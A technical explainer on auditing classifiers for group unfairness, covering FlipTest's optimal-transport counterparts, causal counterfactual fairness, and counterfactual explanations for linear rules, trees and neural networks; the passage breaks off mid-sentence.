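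The map from white applicants to black ones provides another check. Of the 14,649 white applicants in the data, 8,943 (61%) passed while their counterparts failed. Because the classifier passed no real black applicant, this group should include nearly every white applicant who passed, so the white pass rate was probably close to 61%. An exact map would then have given about 615 of the 1,008 black applicants a passing counterpart, but both methods found over 800. On this measure, the two methods' results are closer to each other than to the pass rate of real white applicants, although a causal model does not have to reproduce that rate.

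### Equal arrests or equal rank

The last experiment compares FlipTest with FairTest, an auditing tool by Florian Tramèr and colleagues. FairTest uses a decision tree to split the population, for example into people above and below a certain age, and reports the subgroups in which the protected attribute correlates most strongly with the decision.

Black and colleagues invented two groups of 10,000 people who differ only in their number of arrests. The share of people with $k$ arrests is

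$$\tfrac14\left(\tfrac34\right)^k \text{ in the first group and } \tfrac12\left(\tfrac12\right)^k \text{ in the second},$$

so the averages are 3 arrests and 1. The classifier returns "low risk" for people with no arrests and "high risk" for people with two or more, and tosses a coin for anyone with exactly one. On average it classes 66% of the first group and 37.5% of the second as high risk.

FairTest detected this overall disparity, with a correlation between 0.245 and 0.294. The correlation was lower in every subgroup it tried, because it can split people only by number of arrests, and the classifier treats people with equal arrests identically. The classifier rates everyone with no arrests as low risk and everyone with two or more as high risk. A coarser subgroup, such as people with at most one arrest, still shows a gap because more of the first group have that one arrest. That gap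 is only 5 percentage points, compared with 28 in the whole population.

FlipTest found 2,572 people in the first group whom the classifier called high risk while calling their counterparts low risk, and none the other way. With a single feature, the optimal map pairs people by rank, so it is easy to work out what an exact map would do:

| Rank within group | Arrests, first group | Arrests, second group | Expected flips |
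|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% to 44% | 1 | 0 | 938 |
| 44% to 50% | 2 | 0 | 625 |
| 50% to 75% | 2 to 4 | 1 | 1,250 |
| Highest 25% | 4 or more | 2 or more | 0 |

The fourth row shows a mistake in the paper's text. Black and colleagues write, in both the manuscript and the published version, that people with 1 arrest in the first group correspond to people with 2 to 4 in the second. In fact, people with 2 to 4 arrests in the first group correspond to people with 1 in the second, because the first group has more arrests.

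The expected total is about 2,810 flips, roughly 240 more than the network found, and chance alone would rarely produce a shortfall that large. Under an exact map, flipset members would have 1.65 more arrests than their counterparts on average, compared with 1.44 under the network's map. As in the policing data, the network seems to have changed people too little.

Whether the 2,572 people were treated unfairly depends on what arrests measure. If the number of arrests is a strong sign of future crime, Black and colleagues accept that the auditor should compare people with similar numbers, as FairTest does. By that comparison, the classifier treats similar people alike. If arrests have nothing to do with crime, the comparison is harder to justify. Arrests could also fall between these two cases. If the police arrest members of one group three times as often for the same conduct, someone in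 that group with three arrests has behaved like someone in the other group with one, and comparing people with equal numbers would hide the unfairness. An auditor can't determine which of these situations applies from the arrest records alone.

The two tools differed in the same way on the Chicago data. FairTest found a correlation between race and risk across the whole population, but it described the affected subgroups mainly by age, gang affiliation and recent criminal activity. Only one of the eight subgroups in its output involved narcotics arrests, and the correlation there had the opposite sign to the overall one. Black and colleagues think FairTest detects a different kind of bias and suits features that can justify a difference in treatment.

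### Running the maps in reverse

Black and colleagues check their maps against maps trained in the opposite direction. They compare the raw counts and describe them as consistent overall, but the groups often differ greatly in size. Expressing each count as a share of the group being mapped is more informative, because an exact map would give the same share in both directions.

| Comparison | Decisions in the pair | Forward map | Reverse map |
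|---|---|---|---|
| Policing, everyone | Black person high risk, white person low | 3.1% | 4.9% |
| Policing, officially low risk | Black person high risk, white person low | 1.4% | 4.7% |
| Policing, officially high risk | Black person high risk, white person low | 4.0% | 0% |
| Policing, officially high risk | Black person low risk, white person high | 1.9% | about 30% |
| Hiring | Woman hired, man rejected | 12.2% | 10.8% |
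| Hiring | Woman rejected, man hired | 7.2% | 7.7% |
| Law school | Black applicant fails, white applicant passes | 83% | 61% |

The hiring results are the most reliable. The forward map overstates the gap between the hiring rates, but the reverse map implies the correct figure of 3 percentage points. In the main policing comparison, one map overstates the actual gap of about 4 points and the other understates it. For officially low-risk people, the counts of 499 and 742 differ by a factor of more than three when expressed as shares, though the raw numbers look fairly close. Both maps still indicate that the rule treated black people more harshly.

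For officially high-risk people, it is not even clear which group the rule flagged more often. The forward map suggests that it flagged black people slightly more often, while the reverse map suggests that it flagged white people far more often. The maps probably disagree because the comparison includes few white people, a number the paper gives as 629 in one place and 659 in another.

The June 2019 draft gives the cost function in all the experiments as the L1 distance, but the December manuscript gives it as the square of that distance. Yet the flip counts for the control run, the main policing comparison and the hiring data are identical in both versions. Retraining the networks with a different cost function would almost certainly have changed some of these counts, so one of the descriptions is probably wrong, which matters to anyone trying to reproduce the results.

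### Later use

None of these errors overturns the main result. In each experiment, the flips went mostly or entirely in the direction expected from how the classifier was built, and the transparency reports usually ranked a responsible feature first. But the researchers had planted the bias or could read it from the classifier's weights, and the data had only one to eight features. The experiments did not test whether an auditor who knew nothing about a classifier would reach the right conclusion, or how many false leads they would follow first. The June 2019 draft also warns that the network may work poorly on data with many categorical features, such as occupation or postcode, unless the auditor adapts its design.

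It is hard to find any replication of these experiments by other researchers, or a published audit of a deployed system that uses FlipTest's optimal transport maps. The name has spread further than the method. *ComplAI* (2022), a framework for assessing black-box models, includes a "counterfactual flip-test" that compares people with their nearest neighbours in the other group. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers a similar metric in SageMaker Clarify, its software for detecting bias. AWS's *Counterfactual Fliptest (FT)*, a documentation page, defines it as

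$$FT=\frac{F^+-F^-}{n_d}.$$

Here $n_d$ is the size of the disfavoured group. $F^+$ counts its members who got the unfavourable outcome while their nearest neighbours in the other group got the favourable one, and $F^-$ counts the reverse. When 1 is the favourable output, these labels are the opposite of Black and colleagues'. The page defines the metric but doesn't report an audit. According to another AWS documentation page, *Difference in Conditional Rejection (DCR)*, AWS closed Clarify to new customers on 30 July 2026 and plans no new features for it.

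The formula also leaves out how many decisions changed in the hiring experiment. With the network's counts for women, it gives $(715-1{,}215)/10{,}000=-0.05$. A value this close to zero normally suggests balance, and a user would not learn from it that 1,930 women had received a different decision from their counterparts.

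## Whether a matched counterpart answers the causal question

The flip test's question is causal, but an optimal transport map uses no causal information. Black and colleagues acknowledge that a flip between matched people doesn't prove that group membership caused the flip. Their law school comparison found 835 flips under transport and 811 under a causal model, but it could not show whether the two methods choose the same counterparts. Later mathematical work shows under what conditions they do.

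### Simulating a counterpart

In their law school example, Kusner and colleagues write one equation for a student's undergraduate grade average (GPA) and another for the LSAT score. With two races, the equations are

$$\text{GPA}=b_G+r_G R+f_G F+e_G,\qquad \text{LSAT}=b_L+r_L R+f_L F+e_L.$$

Here $R$ is 1 for a white student and 0 for a black student, $F$ is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and the $b$, $r$ and $f$ terms are constants estimated from the data. The background factors $e_G$ and $e_L$ stand for everything else that affects the results. Kusner and colleagues assume that these factors are independent of race and sex.

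Suppose the equations predict a GPA of 2.9 and an LSAT score of 29 for a black man, and that being white adds 0.4 to the GPA and 8 to the LSAT score. (These numbers are invented.) For a black man with a GPA of 3.0 and an LSAT score of 30, the model constructs a white counterpart in three steps:

1. **Infer the background factors.** He did better than predicted by 0.1 and 1 point, so $e_G=0.1$ and $e_L=1$.
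2. **Change the attribute.** Set $R=1$ and leave his sex and background factors as they are.
3. **Recompute what follows.** His GPA becomes $2.9+0.4+0.1=3.4$ and his LSAT score becomes $29+8+1=38$.

A classifier is counterfactually fair if the change makes no difference to anyone's chance of a favourable decision:

$$\Pr\big(h_{A\leftarrow a}(U)=1\mid X=x,A=a\big)=\Pr\big(h_{A\leftarrow a'}(U)=1\mid X=x,A=a\big).$$

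$U$ stands for the background factors, and the subscript shows the value the model assigns to the protected attribute. The definition uses probabilities because we can't always infer a person's background factors exactly from their features. In another of Kusner and colleagues' models, a hidden variable called knowledge affects GPA, LSAT score and first-year grades. A student's results are compatible with many levels of knowledge, so the student has a range of possible counterparts instead of one.

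The causal test can disagree with the attribute-only flip even when a classifier uses race directly. Suppose a college admits men whose LSAT score is at least the average for men of their own race, which is 29 for black men and 37 for white men. The black man with a score of 30 gets in. If an auditor changes only his race to white, the college rejects him. His causal counterpart is a white man with a score of 38, who gets in. Under this model the rule is counterfactually fair, because it depends only on how far a man's score is from the average for his race.

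### Rival models that fit the same data

To simulate a counterpart, an auditor needs to know which variables affect which and the form of every equation relating them. If the background factors can't be recovered exactly, the auditor also needs their probability distribution. Kusner and colleagues admit that these are strong assumptions and that data generally cannot confirm them, since infinitely many sets of equations can produce the same data.

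Among the eight applicants from the discussion of matching, the women scored 40, 50, 60 and 70, and the men scored 50, 60, 70 and 80. Suppose a background factor $U$ takes the values 40, 50, 60 and 70 equally often among women and men, and a woman's score equals her $U$. In one model, being male adds 10 points at every value of $U$. In another, being male changes the score only when $U=40$, raising it from 40 to 80. Both models reproduce the observed scores exactly.

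If the employer hires everyone who scored at least 60, the first model implies that the woman who scored 50 would have been hired if she had been a man. The rival model implies this only for the woman who scored 40. Even an experiment that could assign sex at random wouldn't show which model is right, because each person would still have only one score. The rival model is hard to believe only because of what we know about people and tests.

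Serious models can also give different answers. In the equations above, being white adds the same number of LSAT points for everyone, while in the knowledge model it multiplies the expected score. With a multiplier of 1.25, a student with an expected score of 24 would gain 6 points and one with an expected score of 36 would gain 9.

Kusner and colleagues therefore regard any causal model as provisional. When several models are plausible, they suggest requiring a predictor to be approximately fair under all of them. An auditor could likewise run the flip test under each model and see whose classification changes every time.

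### Causal counterparts as a matching

De Lara and colleagues observe that a causal model and a transport map both match each person in one group with a counterpart, or with several possible counterparts and their probabilities. An exact transport map also guarantees that the counterparts have the same distribution as the real members of the other group.

Changing everyone's protected attribute in a causal model does not always turn one group's distribution into the other's, but it does if no feature causes the attribute and no hidden factor influences both the attribute and the features. The background factors then have the same distribution in both groups. In that case, the causal matching is one of the candidates for optimal transport, which selects it only if it has the lowest transport cost.

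De Lara and colleagues think this condition almost always holds in fairness problems, because the recorded features usually don't cause a person's race or sex. But it can fail because of how people enter a data set. The law school data, for example, cover only admitted students. If schools held black and white applicants to different standards, the background factors of admitted students would differ by race, even if those of all applicants did not.

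Under any causal model that meets the condition, every counterfactually fair classifier satisfies demographic parity, so a classifier with unequal acceptance rates across groups cannot be counterfactually fair.

### When the cheapest matching is the causal one

In their Theorem 12, De Lara and colleagues prove that optimal transport gives the causal answer if the cost is the squared straight-line distance and four conditions hold:

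- The protected attribute has no causes among the features and shares no hidden causes with them.
- A person's group and features determine their background factors exactly.
- The features have continuous distributions with finite variance.
- The causal map, which takes each person to their causal counterpart, is the gradient of a convex function.

The last condition is the least intuitive. With a single feature, it means the map never reverses the order of two people. If one woman scores higher than another, her counterpart scores at least as high as the other woman's counterpart. With several features, it also requires symmetry between them. If a small increase in someone's experience raises their counterpart's test score, then an equally small increase in their test score must raise their counterpart's experience by the same amount.

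The proof starts from the first two conditions, under which the causal map turns one group's distribution exactly into the other's. Earlier theorems by Yann Brenier and Robert McCann show that only one gradient of a convex function can do this, and that this gradient is the optimal transport map. So if the causal map is the gradient of a convex function, it is the optimal transport map.

The simplest case is a linear model (Corollary 13). Write the features as a vector $X$ and let

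$$X=MX+wA+b+U,$$

where the matrix $M$ describes how the features affect one another and $w$ contains the direct effects of the protected attribute. Solving for $X$ gives

$$X=(I-M)^{-1}(wA+b+U).$$

Changing $A$ from 0 to 1 while keeping $U$ fixed adds $(I-M)^{-1}w$ to everyone's features. The causal map is therefore a constant shift, and so is the optimal transport map. For example, suppose being white adds 0.4 to a student's GPA and directly adds 4 points to the LSAT score, and each extra GPA point adds 10 LSAT points. Being white then raises every student's LSAT score by $4+10\times 0.4=8$ points.

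An auditor doesn't need optimal transport in this case, because the difference between the two groups' averages gives the same shift. A constant shift also requires the two groups' distributions to have the same shape, which an auditor can check. The law school data don't meet this requirement. When De Lara and colleagues shifted black students' records, some of the resulting GPAs exceeded the maximum of 4.0.

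The theorem also covers some models in which the groups differ in spread. Kim and colleagues prove a similar result for linear equations with normally distributed background factors. The spread of these factors may differ between the groups, as long as the proportion is the same for every feature. Optimal transport then matches the causal map, which shifts the group's average and scales everyone's distance from it.

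Theorem 12 does not cover FlipTest, which uses the squared L1 distance. If the causal map is a constant shift, though, part of the theorem's conclusion still holds, because the causal pairing is among those that minimize the average squared L1 distance. Every one-to-one pairing of the same two groups has the same average difference between partners. For any convex cost function, including the squared L1 distance, the average cost is at least the cost of this average difference. A constant shift attains that minimum because every pair has the same difference.

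However, the causal pairing may not be the only one with the lowest cost. Suppose two women have the features (0, 1) and (1, 0), and being male adds 1 to each feature, so their causal counterparts are (1, 2) and (2, 1). Under the squared L1 distance, the causal pairing has a total cost of $2^2+2^2=8$, and swapping the two men gives the same total. Under the squared straight-line distance, the causal pairing totals 4 and the swapped pairing totals 8. FlipTest's cost function can therefore leave the causal pairing tied with others that put different women in the flipset.

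### When transport chooses someone else

De Lara and colleagues also give a causal model for which the two methods disagree:

$$X_1=U_1,\qquad X_2=A X_1^2+U_2.$$

The attribute $A$ is independent of the background factors $U_1$ and $U_2$. When $A$ changes from 0 to 1, a person with features $(x_1,x_2)$ becomes $(x_1,\,x_2+x_1^2)$. The background factors are easy to recover here, so only the symmetry fails. A higher $x_1$ changes the counterpart's second feature, but a higher $x_2$ doesn't change the counterpart's first feature. This map is not a gradient, so it can't be the optimal one.

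Take two people from group 0 with features (1, 12) and (5, 0), and suppose the only people available in group 1 are their two causal counterparts:

| Person | Causal counterpart | Cheapest counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 12) | (1, 13) | (5, 25) |
| (5, 0) | (5, 25) | (1, 13) |
| **Total squared straight-line distance** | 626 | 370 |
| **Total squared L1 distance** | 626 | 578 |

Transport picks the wrong counterparts under both distances. If a classifier accepts anyone whose second feature is at least 20, it rejects both people in group 0. According to the causal model, only the second person would have been accepted as a member of the other group. Transport puts the first person in the flipset instead. Both methods find one flip, so an auditor who compared only the totals would think the methods agreed.

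An auditor rarely knows whether the causal map has the required form. For example, transport matches Bob, who is 190 cm tall and weighs 80 kg, with a female counterpart who is 177 cm tall and weighs 59 kg. Concluding that Bob would have had those measurements as a woman requires assumptions about growth that body measurements alone cannot test.

### A matching that removes every flip

De Lara and colleagues prove in their Proposition 19 that a matching without flips always exists under demographic parity, and they treat this as an ethical risk.

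The employer who adds years of experience to hair length hires A (a woman) and D (a man) and rejects B (a woman) and C (a man). This employer could hide the flips that optimal transport finds by pairing A with D and B with C, then reporting that every woman received the same decision as her male counterpart. These pairs are exact one-to-one matches between real people, so they would pass any check on whether the counterparts are realistic.

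De Lara and colleagues warn that companies could use the freedom to choose a matching to make unfair classifiers look fair. They say that whoever uses a matching must be able to justify it, unless legal experts have prescribed one. The justification is most credible when the auditor commits to it before seeing any decisions, because afterwards it is too easy to find a reason for whichever pairing gives the desired result.

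A dishonest employer could do the same with a causal model. Suppose people come in two background types. Someone of the first type has A's record as a woman and D's as a man, and someone of the second type has B's as a woman and C's as a man. This model fits the four records perfectly and makes the hiring rule counterfactually fair. But it implies that the same person would have had two years of experience as a woman and nine as a man, which few people would accept without evidence. A causal model at least makes such a claim explicit, whereas readers have to infer it from a list of pairs.

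Kim and colleagues use the same fact to examine a classifier. For a model that gives scores, they match people so that the scores within each match are as similar as possible overall. With groups of equal size, this means sorting each group by score and pairing people by rank. They then measure how much the matched people's features differ. If two models are equally fair to the groups as a whole, they prefer the one that gives similar scores to similar people.

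The hiring rule does badly by this measure because it equalises the hiring rates by treating very different people alike. Pairing people by score matches A with D and B with C, and the total distance within these pairs is more than three times the smallest possible.

Kim and colleagues also prove that matching people with similar features helps to limit differences between the two groups' scores within subgroups, such as people over 60. Similar people are likely to belong to the same subgroup, so giving a matched pair similar scores tends to bring the two groups' averages in that subgroup closer. The guarantee applies to scores that change gradually with the features, and it weakens when the two groups differ a lot within the subgroup.

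### Transport along a causal graph

Auditors often know something about which variables affect which without knowing the equations that relate them. For example, they may be willing to assume that undergraduate grades affect LSAT scores and not the reverse. Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic (2025) developed a method for this situation in *Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness*. It requires a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, but estimates the relationships from the data.

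The method handles one feature at a time, and always handles causes before their effects. For a black law student, it works as follows:

1. Find the student's GPA rank among black students. If it is higher than 60% of their GPAs, the counterpart gets the GPA that is higher than 60% of white students' GPAs.
2. Find the student's LSAT rank among black students with a similar GPA.
3. Give the counterpart the LSAT score with the same rank among white students whose GPA is close to the counterpart's new GPA.

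Each step is optimal transport on a single feature, which is easy to compute and explain. The result also extends to people outside the original sample. The method becomes less reliable when a feature has many causes, because few people in the data will be similar in all of them. For categorical features such as occupation, which have no rank to preserve, it estimates the probability of each category and draws one at random.

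The direction of an arrow in the causal graph can change a person's counterpart. In a simulation with two features by Fernandes Machado and colleagues, one person's predicted probability of a positive outcome was 18.2%. The counterpart's probability was 61.4% if the first feature caused the second, and 56.3% if the second caused the first. Plain optimal transport gave 56.5%. With a cutoff of 60%, the decision would flip only if the first feature caused the second. In another simulation, where the two features were independent within each group, adding an arrow in the wrong direction hardly changed the counterparts.

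They also compared three methods on real data: their own, plain optimal transport, and Fairadapt, a software package by Drago Plečko and Nicolai Meinshausen that also uses a causal graph but estimates ranks by regression. For each person in the protected group, they subtracted the person's predicted score from the counterpart's score and averaged the differences:

$$\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i=1}^{n_0}\big[m(x_i^*,1)-m(x_i,0)\big].$$

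Here $m$ is the predicted probability, $x_i^*$ is the counterpart of person $i$, and $n_0$ is the number of people in the protected group. The table gives the results for models that do not use the protected attribute as an input.

| Data | Sequential transport | Plain transport | Fairadapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law school, black students | 0.1817 | 0.1821 | 0.1918 |
| Census income, women | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
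| COMPAS, non-white defendants | 0.00 | −0.09 | −0.05 |

On the law school data, when the model doesn't use race, black students' counterparts have an average predicted probability of above-median grades about 0.18 or 0.19 higher than their own with all three methods. When the model does use race, the results are similarly close, at 0.3723, 0.3727 and 0.3810. But an appendix table gives about 0.20 for sequential transport without race, which would make it the highest of the three, so the small differences between the methods don't mean much.

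This agreement is weak evidence that the methods assign the same counterparts. Any exact matching with white students, even a random one, would give the same average. The comparison therefore mainly shows that all three methods reproduce the white students' scores about equally well.

The methods disagree much more on the other dataset, COMPAS, which contains records of US criminal defendants. The model predicts whether they will reoffend within two years. Plain transport implies that non-white defendants' risk scores would be 9 points lower on average if they were white, while sequential transport implies no change. Exact matchings would have agreed on the average change, so at least two of the three methods produced counterparts whose scores differ from the real comparison group's. Poor estimates could explain this, especially with so many categorical features. A causal graph can also justify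 a difference if it treats a feature such as age as unaffected by race and leaves it unchanged.

### Recent work on pathways and background factors

With a causal graph, an auditor can ask which features a disparity arises through. *Sequential Transport for Causal Mediation Analysis* (Fernandes Machado, Voitsitska and colleagues, 2026) splits the difference between a person and their counterpart into a direct part, which remains when the other features stay fixed, and an indirect part for each feature that changes. For a law student, this could show how much of a change in the predicted grade comes from race itself, how much from GPA and how much from the LSAT score.

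They are cautious about calling these parts causal effects. They point out that drawing race in a causal graph with no arrows into it is only a convention, and does not show that race and the features have no hidden common causes. Without further assumptions, the method describes how a difference between two groups is distributed across features, but doesn't establish what race caused. They also describe the transported counterpart as one choice from a larger set compatible with the data. This position is more modest than De Lara and colleagues' view that the key condition almost always holds.

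*Transporting the Past* (Liu, Fatemi and Sra, 2026) applies optimal transport to the background factors themselves. It studies "backtracking" counterfactuals, which keep every causal equation intact and explain a different event by a different background that could have led to it. Kusner and colleagues' method instead keeps the background and overrides one equation.

Suppose we use the knowledge model of law school results to ask what would have happened if a student had scored 10 points more on the LSAT. Overriding the LSAT equation raises the score and leaves the GPA as it was. Backtracking instead changes the student's background to one that would have produced the higher score, such as greater knowledge, and this would probably have raised the GPA too. When several backgrounds fit the student's record, Liu and colleagues use optimal transport to find the smallest overall change that leads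 to the new score.

Backtracking and Kusner and colleagues' method usually give the same answer to the flip test's question. If nothing in the model causes race, the smallest background change that gives someone a different race leaves their other background factors unchanged, and Kusner and colleagues' method also holds those factors fixed. Backtracking is more useful for questions about features that have causes, such as test scores. But it requires a complete causal model, which FlipTest was designed to do without, and Liu and colleagues have tested their method only on synthetic data.

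## Computing explanations for binary decision rules

A counterfactual explanation is the closest input that would have received a different decision, whereas the flip test fixes the alternative input in advance. A formula gives the closest input for a linear rule, and a short search finds it for a decision tree, but no known fast method is guaranteed to find it for every neural network. Related methods from logic can also determine exactly whether a decision depends on a protected attribute, which random testing cannot do.

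### A linear rule

Suppose a lender approves anyone for whom

$$2\cdot\text{income}+\text{years}+20\cdot\text{man}\geq 100,$$

where income is in thousands of pounds, "years" means years in the current job, and "man" is 1 for men and 0 for women. A woman who earns £30,000 and has been in her job for 20 years scores 80, so the lender refuses her. Another £10,000 of income would get her approved. So would another 20 years in the job, or the 20 points that the rule gives to men.

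She could also combine a smaller raise with fewer extra years. Let $\delta$ be the change in her income and years, $w=(2,1)$ the weights and $s=20$ the points she lacks. She needs $w\cdot\delta\geq s$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $w\cdot\delta\leq\|w\|\,\|\delta\|$, where $\|\cdot\|$ is straight-line length, so every successful change satisfies

$$\|\delta\|\geq\frac{s}{\|w\|}.$$

A change reaches this minimum only if it points in the same direction as $w$ and brings her exactly to the threshold, which gives

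$$\delta^*=\frac{s}{\|w\|^2}\,w=\frac{20}{5}(2,1)=(8,4).$$

With an income of £38,000 and 24 years in the job, she scores exactly 100. The length of this change is about 8.9, compared with 10 when only her income changes.

The L1 distance, which adds up absolute differences, gives a different answer. The smallest change is then to income alone, because each unit of income adds two points and each year adds only one. Wachter and colleagues prefer this kind of distance because it tends to give explanations that change few features, which makes them easier to understand.

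If we include sex as a third feature, the weights become $(2,1,20)$ and the formula gives about $(0.10,\,0.05,\,0.99)$. The woman would need £100 more income, 18 more days in her job and 99% of a change from woman to man, which is absurd. If sex can only be 0 or 1, the closest alternative is to be a man, at a distance of 1. But this distance treats a change of sex as no larger than a £1,000 raise. If a change of sex counted as 9 units, the closest alternative would again be $(8,4)$.

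### Searching with gradients

Most classifiers have no such formula. For models that produce a score $f(x)$, such as neural networks, Wachter and colleagues minimise

$$\lambda\,(f(x')-y')^2+d(x,x'),$$

where $y'$ is the score they want and $d(x,x')$ is the distance from the original input $x$. A small $\lambda$ keeps $x'$ near the original, and they increase it until the score is close enough to the target. The search follows the gradient, which shows how a small change in each feature affects the objective. It can stop at a point that is better than its surroundings but not the best overall, so they start from several random points and keep the best result. An auditor with only black-box access would have to estimate the gradients from many queries.

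The distance divides the change in each feature by its median absolute deviation, which measures how much the feature typically varies. Features that vary more can therefore change more. But for a yes-or-no feature, the median absolute deviation is zero whenever one value is more common than the other, so the auditor must choose another scale for sex or race.

They tried the method on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, undergraduate grades and LSAT scores. For each of five students, they looked for the closest input with an average predicted grade. At first the search treated race as an ordinary number and returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4, although the data contain only 0 and 1. So they ran the search once with race fixed at each permitted value and kept the closer result. With unscaled squared distances, one student's undergraduate average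 rose to 8.4, more than twice the maximum. With scaled absolute distances, the students' undergraduate averages did not change.

In the final results, the explanations for both black students included changing their race to white, so the predictions for them depended on race. One of them needed both a change of race and an LSAT score of 33.5 instead of 28. The explanations for the three white students changed only the LSAT score.

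Researchers also search for the smallest change when they construct adversarial perturbations, which are barely visible changes to an image that make a classifier mislabel it. Wachter and colleagues conclude from this that an alternative input has to be possible as well as close to the original.

### Changes that a person can make

For linear rules, Ustun and colleagues restrict the search to realistic actions. A person cannot, for example, become younger, hold half a credit card or lose a doctorate. Their method lists the permitted changes for each feature, assigns each change a cost, and solves an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each listed change has a variable that is 1 if the person makes the change and 0 otherwise. The solution includes at most one change per feature and has the lowest total cost among those that gain enough points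 to cover the shortfall. Users can add conditions, such as allowing only one of several features to change.

Each change on the list has its own cost, so the costs can follow almost any pattern. One of the cost functions uses a person's rank in the population, so moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income has a higher cost than moving from the 50th to the 55th.

The solver either finds the easiest permitted action that works or proves that there is none. In the reported experiments, this took less than a tenth of a second. Suppose the woman in the example can raise her income by at most £5,000 and is willing to wait three years. The most she can gain is $2\times 5+3=13$ points, and she needs 20, so she has no recourse, although a man with the same record would get the loan without changing anything.

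Ustun and colleagues trained a series of logistic regressions on the credit records of 30,000 people, with an increasing penalty on using many features. Accuracy barely changed, but under the larger penalties some people could do nothing to get approved. For the others, the typical effort nearly doubled, from moving a feature by 20 percentiles to moving one by 39. Ustun and colleagues traced this lack of recourse to a feature that recorded whether someone had *ever* defaulted on a loan. A developer could record only recent defaults instead.

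A flipset in their sense is a list of successful actions. To build it, the solver finds the easiest action, rules out changing that same combination of features, and solves the problem again. Without limits on what she can do, the woman's list could include earning £10,000 more, spending 20 more years in the job, or earning £8,000 more and spending four more years in the job.

Such a list can mislead if it leaves out what must stay the same. Suppose she gets the extra £10,000 by moving to a new employer. Her years in the job fall to zero, her score is $2\times 40+0=80$, and the lender refuses her again. Ustun and colleagues suggest also telling people which features they must not change, or recommending actions with some margin.

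### Trees and forests

A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether income is at least £40,000, and each path ends in a leaf with a decision. The survey *On the computation of counterfactual explanations* (2019) describes a simple exact method, which finds the smallest change to the input that leads to each leaf with the desired decision, then takes the smallest of these changes.

Each leaf of an ordinary tree corresponds to a box, with a lower and an upper limit for every feature. The closest point in a box is easy to find, because any feature already within its limits stays the same and any other moves to the nearest limit. Suppose a tree approves anyone who earns at least £40,000, and also anyone who earns between £35,000 and £40,000 and has at least 22 years in the job. For the woman with an income of £30,000 and 20 years in the job, the first box is 10 units of income away.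 The second is 5 units of income and 2 years away, a straight-line distance of about 5.4, so the explanation is the closest point in the second box, an income of £35,000 and 22 years in the job.

Some trees test weighted sums of features instead, such as whether twice the income plus the years is at least 90. As *Counterfactual Explanations for Oblique Decision Trees* (2021) explains, their leaves correspond to regions with slanted sides. Finding the closest point in a region requires solving a small optimisation problem, but the search over leaves works the same way.

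Random forests and similar models combine the outputs of many trees. The decision is still constant within boxes, but each box is now the intersection of one leaf from each tree. The number of boxes can grow exponentially, so checking each one may be impossible.

One solution is to give up the guarantee of finding the closest alternative. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada (2023), in *Very fast, approximate counterfactual explanations for decision forests*, search only the boxes that contain at least one real data point. This is fast even for large forests and favours realistic results, but it may miss a closer alternative in an empty box. Exact methods usually encode the whole forest as a mixed-integer program, in which only some variables must be whole numbers, and run the solver from scratch for each person.

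In *Counterfactual Maps*, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2026) do most of the computation once, in advance. They convert the forest into a set of boxes that gives exactly the same decisions, and sort the boxes that share a decision into nested groups. To explain a decision, the method searches the closest groups first. It skips a group if the nearest edge of the space it occupies is farther away than the closest box found so far, so it can't miss the optimum. For forests of 100 trees, each up to five questions deep, it found the smallest change within a fraction of a second on all five data sets. An auditor with thousands of decisions to explain would save a lot of time if the preparation is feasible, but the number of boxes is still exponential in the worst case.

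### What makes the search hard

*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) collects what has been proved about computing these explanations for different classifiers. For a linear rule or a single decision tree, the smallest change to the input that flips the decision can be found in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

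Deciding whether a change of a given size can flip the decision is NP-complete for ReLU networks, a common type of neural network in which each unit outputs the larger of its weighted input and zero. Checking a proposed change is easy, but no polynomial-time algorithm can solve the problem in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The problem is also NP-hard for models that add up the outputs of many decision trees.

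Artelt and colleagues prove that Wachter's objective is hard even to approximate in the worst case for models with yes-or-no features. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a result within a factor of $2^{p(n)}$ of the optimum, where $n$ is the size of the model and $p$ is any polynomial. This holds even for ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

Their proofs use 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition requires at least one of three statements to be true. A network with one hidden layer can count the violated conditions, using one hidden unit for each. If the desired output is zero, the squared error can be zero when the problem has a solution and is at least 1 when it doesn't. When the objective gives distance a tiny weight, its minimum is therefore close to zero in the first case and at least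 1 in the second. A method that came within even an enormous factor of the optimum could distinguish the two cases, and so would solve 3-SAT.

In this construction, the hard part is finding any input with the desired output. An auditor of a lending system has an easier problem, because every approved applicant is a valid alternative for someone the lender refused, though perhaps a distant one. The theorems also concern the worst case and don't cover continuous features such as income.

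Exact solvers can still handle some neural networks. Fixing which units of a ReLU network output zero makes the network behave like a linear rule, for which the smallest change is easy to compute. But 40 units have about a trillion on-off patterns, so the solver has to rule out large groups of them at once. Most software for counterfactual explanations uses either gradients or an evolutionary search that repeatedly modifies a set of candidate inputs and keeps the best. Artelt and colleagues write that these methods usually can't guarantee the smallest change, and suggest aiming for reasonable explanations instead.

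If such a method finds that changing sex flips a decision, the auditor can confirm it by submitting the altered record, but the decision may still depend on sex even if the method finds nothing.

### Sufficient reasons

Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, instead ask which of a person's characteristics guarantee the decision. They consider classifiers whose features are all yes-or-no. A sufficient reason is a set of the person's characteristics that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are, but no longer does if we remove any one characteristic. A decision can have several sufficient reasons.

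They call a decision biased if changing one or more protected features, and nothing else, can reverse it. This is the attribute-only flip. According to their Theorem 4, a decision is biased if and only if each of its sufficient reasons contains at least one protected feature.

Suppose a decision about a person has a sufficient reason without protected features. Anyone who differs from that person only in protected features still has every characteristic in that reason and gets the same decision, so the decision is unbiased. Every sufficient reason for a biased decision therefore contains a protected feature.

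Conversely, if the decision is unbiased, everyone with the same unprotected characteristics gets the same decision, so these characteristics together guarantee it. We can drop unneeded characteristics one at a time until all the rest are needed for the guarantee, which leaves a sufficient reason without protected features. So if every sufficient reason contains a protected feature, the decision must be biased.

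### Bob and Lisa

Darwiche and Hirth illustrate the theorem with a college that admits applicants according to

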